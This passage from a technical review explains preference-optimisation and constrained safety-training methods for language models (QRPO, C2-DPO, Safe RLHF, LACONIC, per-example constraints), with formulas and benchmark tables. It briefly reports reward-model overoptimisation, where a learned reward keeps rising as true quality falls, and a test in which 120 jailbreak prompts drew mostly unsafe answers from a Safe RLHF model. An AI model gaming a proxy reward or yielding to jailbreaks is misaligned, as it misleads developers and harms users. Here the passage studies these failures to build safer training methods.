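| 1.00 (top-ranked) | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | unchanged |
| 0.50 (median) | 15 times less likely |
| 0.00 (bottom-ranked) | 2,200 times less likely |

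These factors also determine how often the trained model should give answers of each rank. The best tenth of the reference model's answers should make up 63% of the trained model's output, and the worse half less than 1%. A developer who wants other proportions can apply a function $f$ to the quantile, which changes the constant to the integral of $e^{f(t)/\beta}$ from 0 to 1. With $f(t) = \log t$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives the same distribution of answers as sampling 11 from the reference model and keeping the best. In preliminary experiments, this version did slightly worse than the plain quantile.

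The break-even quantile rises as $\beta$ shrinks, reaching 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.001$, so most answers should become less likely at small $\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a dataset of preference pairs in which the preferred answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, both became less likely. The drop for preferred answers follows from the training target here, whereas in DPO it is a side effect.

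### How QRPO compares with pairwise methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO is a preference method that drops the reference model and scores answers by their average log-probability per token. The researchers trained 225 models with each method, varying the starting model, the data, the learning rate and $\beta$, and chose the best settings on separate validation data. All four methods learned from the same reward model, ArmoRM, and the researchers converted its scores into preferences for DPO and SimPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length because the benchmark's judge tends to favour longer answers.

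| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO beat DPO by about ten points in one setting and had no advantage in another. Without the length adjustment, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral settings.

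Programming is a more natural test, since the share of unit tests a program passes is already an absolute score. QRPO raised the Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. Its lead over DPO is modest, given an uncertainty of about ±1 point for QRPO and ±1.4 points for DPO.

Among the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, those from DPO and SimPO showed a clear length bias. The reward implied by the trained policy rose the more an answer exceeded the usual length for its prompt. Models from QRPO and REBEL showed much less bias. ArmoRM's developers trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting its scores into preferences lost that correction. REBEL also works on pairs, so the benefit seems to come from using the scores rather than from giving each answer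 its own target. The experiments did not include PPO or GRPO, which already learn from absolute scores.

### Adding constraints to DPO

A target ratio gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second. The paper shows that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so moving probability to other answers is not penalised. Under this objective, a dataset answer that scores no higher than the best answer outside the dataset should keep at most 37% of its reference probability, even if raters preferred it.

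C2-DPO therefore limits how much probability can leave the pair. One version keeps the sum of the two probabilities at its reference value, and the other does the same for their product. In the earlier example, DPO let two answers that both started at 20% fall to 10% and 1%. With a fixed sum, the same tenfold ratio requires 36.4% and 3.6%; with a fixed product, it requires 63% and 6.3%. The product version adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

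$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

In the first version of the paper, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) set $\lambda$ to 0.0002, so training discourages a violation without ruling it out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 200 prompts. The product version did better than the sum version, although the sum version limits the preferred answer's probability more strictly. The product version also scored higher than DPO and three related methods on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and beat DPO with a 13-billion-parameter model. On a summarisation task, it helped only when the model sampled more randomly. Asadi and colleagues also observed that the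 best models usually came from raising the probability of some answers outside the dataset, so the improvement in quality may not come from controlling the two known answers exactly.

Yang and colleagues constrain the ranking instead. Their Constrained Preference Optimization adds a term to the RLHF objective: $\gamma$ times the average log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Writing those log-odds as $\delta$, the resulting loss is

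$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The margin $m$ raises the optimal log-odds by $m/\beta$, and a large enough $\gamma$ makes the preferred answer more likely than the other in every pair. But with one label per pair, the loss still falls as the gap between the two answers widens, so the margin does not create a stopping point.

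Developers also can't use the formula as written for long answers. A 200-token reply with an average probability of one half per token has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$, so the margin would be around $10^{60}$ with $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the experiments. That value of $\gamma$ makes sense only if the probabilities are rescaled in some way. One of the paper's theorems uses a constant margin of $2\gamma$, which would add only 5 to the log-odds at $\beta = 0.1$, too little to correct every pair when the reference log-odds have a standard deviation of nearly 47.

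The method did improve scores. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9% for SimPO, 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult requests, it reached 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The small lead on AlpacaEval 2 may partly reflect tuning, because the chosen value of $\gamma$ was the one that scored best in a separate test on that benchmark.

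The differences were larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by first fine-tuning it on rejected answers. With a new judge, DPO then had a length-adjusted win rate of 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for Constrained Preference Optimization.

Yang and colleagues also describe E-CPOC, a variant with a hard constraint in which the developer sets a minimum log-odds for every pair, but they have not tested it in experiments. It avoids the need for a reward model by assuming the smallest possible reward gap, which makes it overshoot the developer's minimum. In the earlier example, where the preferred answer has a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, requiring the preferred answer to be at least twice as likely as the rejected one gives an optimum where it is about 15 times as likely.

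### How exact is the value?

QRPO's formula for the constant is exact, but it uses an estimated quantile. With 20 reference answers, the estimated quantile of a median answer has a standard error of 0.11. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of about three. Matrenok and colleagues used only three reference answers per prompt for the UltraFeedback results and one for Magpie-Air. With one, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. These rough targets still raised chat scores, which suggests that the gains did not depend on hitting precise probabilities.

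The best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$, where the optimum multiplies the probability of an answer that scores below all the reference answers by about $10^{-1444}$. Training can move towards this optimum but will stop far short of it. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum is hard to reach and saw models trained with a small $\beta$ improve quickly, then deteriorate sharply. They recommend several rounds with a larger $\beta$, updating the reference model after each. For a fixed reward, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.01$, but QRPO's quantiles change with each new reference model, so the equivalence is only a rough guide.

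*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivations of DPO and IPO assume that training can reach any policy. Limited model capacity, early stopping, regularisation and rounding all prevent this. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum also depends on how the developer samples the answers to compare, even if people's preferences stay the same.

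Even perfect training with QRPO would not give a 95% refusal rate to a developer who wanted one. Suppose a program gives refusals a reward of 1 and compliant answers a reward of 0. In QRPO's version for rewards with few possible values, a refusal has a quantile of 1 and a compliant answer has a quantile equal to the reference model's compliance rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, a prompt that the reference model refuses 50% of the time ends up with a refusal rate of 99.3%, and one that it refuses 10% of the time ends up at 23%.

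A developer could give the squared loss a more direct target. If the reference model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the developer could train every refusal to become $0.95/p$ times as likely and every compliant answer $0.05/(1-p)$ times as likely, which gives a refusal rate of exactly 95% at the optimum. But this requires an estimate of $p$ for each prompt, and the loss never measures the trained model's refusal rate, so it cannot correct the targets if that rate is wrong.

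## How can training keep average behaviour within a limit?

Constrained training measures the behaviour while the model is changing. The developer sets a limit, such as harmful text in at most 5% of answers, and the training program repeatedly checks fresh answers against it. The program raises the penalty for harm when the rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. The developer therefore chooses the rate directly, instead of choosing $\beta$ or a reward gap and then finding out what rate it produces.

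### The Lagrangian and its two updates

With the 0-or-1 harm indicator $c(x,y)$ from earlier as an answer's cost and $d$ as the limit on the average cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

A Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ as the weight on the constraint:

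$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

Training finds the policy that maximises this expression and the multiplier $\lambda$ that minimises it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the last bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the expression without bound, so such a policy cannot be the solution.

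In practice, training alternates between two updates. The first holds $\lambda$ fixed and trains the policy for a few steps on the reward $r - \lambda c$, using PPO or GRPO. The second measures the average cost $\hat{c}$ of a batch of new answers and moves the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{c} - d)\}$$

Suppose the limit is 5%, the batch contains 12% harmful answers and the step size $\eta$ is 2. The multiplier rises by $2 \times (0.12 - 0.05) = 0.14$, say from 0.50 to 0.64. If a later batch contains 3% harmful answers, the multiplier falls by 0.04. It cannot fall below zero, so the penalty never becomes a bonus for harm. *PPO-Lagrangian* is the usual name for the version with PPO, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses that name for the method behind Safe RLHF, described below.

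### Compared with a penalty set by hand

A developer could skip the second update and keep the penalty $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. The problem is then ordinary RLHF with the reward $r - \lambda c$, so the earlier closed-form optimum applies. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 12% of the time, harmful answers earn 0.05 more reward because they do more of what the user asked, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

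| Fixed penalty | Harmful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.145 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 1.1% |

A fixed penalty of 0.145 gives the desired 5% rate of harmful answers, and the multiplier would settle at the same value. Finding the penalty by hand takes several training runs, and the result soon goes out of date. If a new reward model increased the reward advantage of harmful answers to 0.15, the old penalty would let their rate rise to 12.5%, while the multiplier would rise to 0.245 and bring the rate back to 5%.

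Without the KL penalty, no fixed value would hold the rate of harmful answers at 5% in this example. Below 0.05, the optimal policy would always give harmful answers, and above 0.05 it would never give them. At exactly 0.05, every rate would score the same.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method into preference-based fine-tuning in *Safe RLHF*. They started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared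 with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety data trains a separate cost model, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h) - c(y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\, c(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_s\, c(y_s)\big)$$

where $y_h$ is the answer ranked as more harmful, $y_s$ is the other answer, and each $s$ is +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. A cost score therefore has a fixed zero, which reward scores lack, and a limit on its average means something.

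Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, each time collecting new answers and labels and training new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. In human evaluators' comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, equivalent under the standard Elo formula to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

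The constraint applied to the average cost score, not to the percentage of harmful answers. The developers could shift the score's threshold, but they had not set 2.45% as a target. The improvement came from three rounds of fresh data as well as from the multiplier.

A more direct test of the multiplier compared it with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness over safety, and penalties of 5 or more did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, with GPT-4 as the judge. Some fixed penalty should have the same optimum as the final multiplier, so the gap may exist because the seven values were too widely spaced, or because changing the penalty during training helps.

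### Stopping the reward at the right level

In the same month, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied constraints to the reward itself in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. A learned reward can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, as in the "gold" reward experiment described earlier. They therefore located the reward value at which quality starts to fall, which they call a proxy point, and trained the model to reach that value and stay there.

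The researchers trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and diversity. Training on one reward at a time showed the value of each reward at which quality peaked. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from these separate peaks, and using the jointly estimated pair as the target gave better results.

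The most successful version, ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. An equality constraint needs a multiplier that can become negative, so that training pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. Both rewards ended close to their targets. The quality score was higher than with ordinary PPO, even though the researchers had chosen PPO's fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The quality score also held up better than PPO's when training ran three times as long. Moving the targets 10% up or down lowered the final quality.

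Another version maximised the rewards subject to an upper limit on each. It stayed within the limits, but its training was unstable and it performed worse, probably because the objective pushed up the same rewards that the constraints held down. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach to a single reward model built from a language model.

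ξ-PPO comes closer to a stated value than any of the modified preference losses, because training measures the quantity and corrects it in both directions. Choosing the value still requires access to a trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the targets within one training run, which saved a lot of computation but still had to query that measure repeatedly.

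### Finding the multiplier before training

Alternating updates make training expensive and often unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid them by calculating the multiplier first. For any $\lambda$, the best policy has the closed form from earlier, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. Substituting it into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

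$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda d$$

The slope of this function is $d$ minus the average cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$. When the constraint affects the solution, the function is therefore lowest where the average cost equals the limit. In the example above, the minimum is at 0.145. Because the function is smooth and convex, an optimiser can find its minimum without training the language model, which then needs only one round of ordinary training. One version, MoCAN, uses reward and cost models, and the other, PECAN, uses preference data. But the sum is an average of exponentials over the reference model's answers, and when $\beta$ is small, estimating it from samples presents the difficulty that QRPO was designed to avoid.

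SACPO (Wachi and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$ is a product of one factor for reward and one for cost. A developer can therefore train the model for helpfulness with DPO, then use the result as the reference model for safety training. SafeDPO (Kim and colleagues, 2025) also turns the constrained problem into supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Both methods need less computation than PPO, but they don't repeatedly measure the rate of the behaviour during training, so the multiplier can't correct it when it is wrong.

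That matters because a real network rarely reaches the ideal distribution. Suppose training achieves only half of the intended change in log-odds. In the example, harmful answers would fall from 12% to 7.8%, not to 5%, and a one-shot method would stop there. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, return to repeated updates for this reason, but train the policy much more fully before each change to the multiplier. Their method would measure the 7.8%, raise the multiplier and train again. They prove that it finds the best constrained policy up to a gap that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal one. A larger multiplier can make up for weak training, but it cannot produce behaviour the network is unable to represent. The method also takes more computation, since each change to the multiplier requires another round of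 training.

### Why the updates oscillate

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why the ordinary alternating method can keep missing the limit. The multiplier keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The cost then falls too far, the multiplier comes down, and the cycle repeats.

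Their mathematical example has two quantities, $x$ and $y$. One update raises the product $xy$ by changing $x$, and the other lowers it by changing $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

The solution is the point where both are zero. Each step multiplies the distance from that point by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the pair spirals outwards and is 64% further away after 100 steps. The average of many steps may still be close to the solution, and most guarantees for these methods cover only that average. But developers release the last version of a model rather than an average of all the versions produced during training.

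The optimistic method of Li and colleagues first predicts where the policy and the multiplier will be after the next step, then updates each using the predicted value of the other. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before the cost overshoots. In the two-number example, the same step size now brings the pair closer to the solution, to about 60% of the original distance after 100 steps. For constrained RLHF, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the solution if training can reach any distribution, and to a neighbourhood of the solution if the policy is a neural network. The proof assumes that some policy meets the constraint with a margin.

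The example somewhat overstates the problem because it has no KL penalty. That penalty damps the cycle, so ordinary updates can settle if their steps are small enough. When $\beta$ is very small, the damping is weak and the steps have to be small too.

### The case for absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both Safe RLHF's cost model and its moving multiplier. The cost model's comparison loss raises the cost of the slightly worse of two answers even when both are harmless. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

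That count does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which has two label terms for every comparison, so ten comparisons add twenty label terms. If the model could give each answer any score, and the rankings never ranked a safe answer as more harmful than an unsafe one, minimising the loss would give no safe answer a score above zero. A real cost model can still make mistakes, but the number of comparisons doesn't explain them.

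The evidence about those mistakes is stronger. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat as a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers with absolute safe or unsafe labels. They then ran it and Safe RLHF's cost model on Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The new classifier labelled 786 answers safe, and human experts agreed on about 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model labelled only 94 safe, and the experts agreed on about 86. The two models' safe labels were equally reliable, but Safe RLHF's model rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. Many of these contained alarming words, as in a harmless reply about picking a lock. Dai and colleagues had measured a classification accuracy of 85% to 96% on their own data, so either their cost model transfers very poorly or the two teams drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

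For the policy, Pandit and colleagues replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\}$$

They also add the usual KL penalty. Unlike the hand-set penalties in the earlier table, the penalty for exceeding the limit vanishes as soon as the average is within it. In the table's example, every fixed $\lambda$ above 0.145 would give exactly 5% at the optimum, whereas an ordinary penalty of 0.30 reduced the rate to 1.1%. The developer therefore only needs to choose a large enough $\lambda$. A logarithmic barrier is an alternative that acts before the limit is reached. Its penalty grows to infinity as the average cost approaches $d$ from below, so training has to start from a model that already meets the limit.

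The "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem that, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ whenever $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The reasoning is that the extra reward from breaking the limit must be at least as large as the penalty. But average rewards can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$, so the threshold for $\lambda$ should be $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an allowed excess of one percentage point, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 200. Pandit and colleagues used a "moderate" value chosen by experiment, so the theorem does not certify the models they trained.

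In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, their model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5% on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, it was 51.9% and 60.0%. Evaluators judged 948 of the harmlessness comparisons with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, to be ties. The evidence is stronger for absolute labels than for the fixed penalty, because the comparison with Safe RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty.

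### LACONIC: a limit on average length

Answer length avoids the difficulty of judging harm, because a program can count tokens. Models that reason step by step often write far more than a problem needs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise the share of correct answers to mathematics problems subject to an average budget of $B$ tokens. The multiplier update uses the average length $\bar{L}$ of the current batch:

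$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right)$$

with a floor at zero and a ceiling. If the budget is 2,000 tokens, the batch averages 2,400 and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.002.

LACONIC sets an answer's cost to zero if its length $L$ is within the budget $B$, and to $(L - B)/B$ if it is longer. Using $(L - B)/B$ for every answer would keep rewarding shorter answers even below the budget. In a trial with that cost, answers collapsed early in training to extremely short, useless text. GRPO makes the problem worse. If all the answers in a rollout group are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny length penalty into a full-strength signal. Under LACONIC's rule, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5 and earns 0.9,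 while a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 1. The ceiling on the multiplier prevents a short wrong answer from scoring above a long correct one.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with four budgets and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training budget | Average length in tests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5,176 tokens | 51.1% |
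| 2,000 tokens | 2,462 tokens | 50.3% |
| 1,750 tokens | 2,410 tokens | 49.1% |
| 1,500 tokens | 2,119 tokens | 48.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,643 tokens | 47.1% |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model's answers became 52% shorter and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Another method, which used a fixed length penalty, reached 47.2% accuracy with 3,277 tokens. On a second model with a budget of 1,500 tokens, average length fell from 9,940 tokens to 2,914, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%.

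During training, the average stayed near the budget without retuning for each budget. In the tests, the average was 23% above the largest budget and 64% above the smallest. The test problems were different, and the researchers capped answers at about 4,000 tokens in training but 32,000 in the tests. The multiplier can only correct the average measured during training, so the limit held for the training problems under the training conditions.

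An average limit suits this task because it lets the model use tokens saved on easy problems for harder ones. With the 2,000-token budget, the model used an average of 3,976 tokens on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. A strict cap on every answer would have prevented this. A user who wants one particular length needs a different method, in which the prompt states the number.

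### Rare and severe violations

The same flexibility is dangerous when the limit is on harm, because some answers can exceed the limit while the average stays within it. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to stay within the limit, but they switched to an average because the stricter requirement is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

One multiplier applies to all prompts, so those that start out worse tend to stay worse. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 2% of the time on half of the prompts and 22% of the time on the other half. If the reward advantage of harmful answers is the same everywhere, constrained training with a 5% limit reduces the rates to 0.7% and 9.3%. The average is exactly 5%, but the rate on half of the prompts is still well above the limit.

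Averaging can also hide how serious a violation is. Safe RLHF scores each answer with a cost that can be negative, so very safe answers offset harmful ones. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores +90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. A cost of 0 or 1 prevents this, but it gives a mild insult the same cost as instructions for a weapon. The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* doesn't solve either problem, since Pandit and colleagues also apply it to the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two later methods that replace the average. HC-RLHF uses a high-confidence guarantee instead, and RAD uses a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

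The average also depends on which prompts the developer includes, and people who want harmful answers choose their prompts deliberately. Pandit and colleagues gave a Safe RLHF model 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. Their own classifier rated 98 of the 120 answers unsafe.

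## Can a limit hold for every input, or with a stated certainty?

A developer can enforce a limit on every training example instead of on their average, but training cannot guarantee that the model will generalise well enough to stay within the limit on new prompts. Guarantees about the average are easier to prove. A statistical test can cap the chance of releasing a model whose average breaks the limit, and cautious updates can keep the average within the limit throughout training.

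### One multiplier for each training example

A shared multiplier is too weak for some prompts and needlessly strong for others. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead uses pointwise constraints, which give each training example its own limit and multiplier.

In the earlier example, harmful answers started at 2% on half of the prompts and 22% on the other half, and a shared multiplier reduced these rates to 0.7% and 9.3%. With separate multipliers, if harmful answers earn 0.05 more reward and the KL weight is 0.1, the safer prompts need no penalty and their rate settles at 3.3%. The multiplier for the other prompts rises to 0.22, which lowers their rate to the 5% limit.

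The method of Hounie and colleagues is supervised, so each limit applies to the probability that the model gives to a particular text, not to a count of harmful answers in a sample. In their safety task, training keeps the model close, in KL divergence, to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary requests. The probability of a standard refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every ordinary request. The second limit discourages needless refusals.

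These thresholds apply to the average log-probability per token, so they are not refusal rates. A 20-token refusal that just meets a threshold of −0.24, one of the values the researchers tried, has a total probability of $e^{-4.8}$, or 0.8%. The model may refuse far more often than that, because many other wordings also count as refusals.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ exceeds its limit, which is negative when there is slack. An ordinary Lagrangian adds $\lambda_i v_i$ to the loss. The augmented Lagrangian adds this instead, with a fixed positive number $\alpha$:

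$$\alpha \max\left\{0,\; v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right\}^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}$$

The gradient of the example's constraint then has a weight of $\max\{0, \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i\}$ instead of $\lambda_i$. With $\lambda_i = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, an example that exceeds its limit by 0.3 has a weight of 1.1, and one that is 0.3 below its limit has a weight of zero. The penalty changes immediately with the current violation, while the multiplier changes more slowly. Each time an example appears in a batch, its multiplier changes by a step size times $\max\{v_i, -\lambda_i/(2\alpha)\}$.

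The quadratic term also helps because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so there may be no multiplier for which minimising the ordinary Lagrangian gives the right answer. Suppose the loss is $-p^2$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and the limit is $p \le 0.5$. The best permitted value is 0.5. But $-p^2 + \lambda(p - 0.5)$ curves downwards, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 for every $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the augmented Lagrangian has its minimum at 0.5.

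Hounie and colleagues compared the augmented and ordinary versions on a task that ranks passages by relevance, using a score that reaches 1 when the right passage always comes first. The augmented version scored up to 0.743 and the ordinary one up to 0.711. With a very small step size for the multipliers, the ordinary version fell to 0.488, while the augmented version stayed above 0.72. Storing one extra number per example did not noticeably slow training.

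### Limits that the model cannot meet

Strict limits give a single bad example a lot of influence. If an annotator has labelled a harmless question as unsafe, the model may be unable to meet that example's limit without refusing similar harmless questions, and the multiplier will keep growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen the limit for example $i$ by $u_i$, which adds $\rho u_i^2$ to the loss.

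At the solution, $u_i = \lambda_i/(2\rho)$, so the limits hardest to enforce receive the most slack. An example with a multiplier of 4 gets a slack of 0.1 when $\rho$ is 20 and 0.4 when $\rho$ is 5. As $\rho$ grows without bound, the strict limits return. The squared penalty strongly discourages large violations, whereas a rule that exempted 1% of examples would not limit how badly those examples could fail. However, a difficult prompt with a correct label can receive as much slack as a mislabelled one, and the difficult prompt may matter most.

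### Results in the worst 5% of cases

Hounie and colleagues measured the worst violations using conditional value at risk, here the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test cases. The table compares three kinds of training, and its units differ between tasks.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
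| Deciding when to use a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

The largest model in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters. The safety task used about 12,000 unsafe prompts and Llama-7B, which was first fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-following examples. GPT-5.1 compared each trained model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. A separate classifier judged whether answers to another set of prompts were harmless.

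| Training | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Win rate on ordinary requests | Answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 74.7% | 15.7% | 78.6% |
| Limit on the average, looser | 70.0% | 44.2% | 88.0% |
| Limit on the average, stricter | 100.0% | 41.2% | 96.4% |
| Limit on every example | 99.8% | 45.0% | 96.6% |
| Limit on every example, relaxed | 73.0% | 46.8% | 76.6% |

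Refusing practically every unsafe prompt therefore lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points with a limit on every example, and by 9 points with a limit on the average. Hounie and colleagues attribute the difference to the average-limit model moving further from its starting point. This explanation is uncertain because they report that model's KL divergence as 0.17 in one table and 5 in another. The relaxed version is also less clearly better than they suggest. At a similar refusal rate, it had a higher win rate than the looser average limit, but the classifier judged far fewer of its answers harmless.

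In the tool task, a model could call a tool, ask for missing information, admit that the available tools could not help, or answer directly, which counted as a hallucination. With an average limit, Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87 for admitting that it could not help but only 60 for asking for missing information. With a limit on every example, these scores were 79 and 77, and overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.5%. DPO reached 78.7% accuracy but hallucinated in 5.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the limit on every example. On a second model of similar size, the limit on every example beat the average limit by less than two percentage points of accuracy.

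The ranking result overstates the benefit of setting a limit on every example. In the runs with that kind of limit, the right passage had to outscore the others by 1 or 3 points, but in the runs with an average limit it had to outscore them by an average of 50 to 100 points. Scores in the average-limit runs were therefore on a much larger scale, and so were violations. Ranking quality does not depend on that scale, and it differed less but still clearly, at 0.74 with a limit on every example and at best 0.64 with an average limit.

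When Hounie and colleagues raised the fixed penalty from 1 to 10, the average of the worst 5% of violations fell from 112 to 21, although they also conclude that a larger fixed penalty does not reduce the largest violations. The model still ranked passages less accurately than with a limit on every example, and it favoured longer passages.

### From training examples to new prompts

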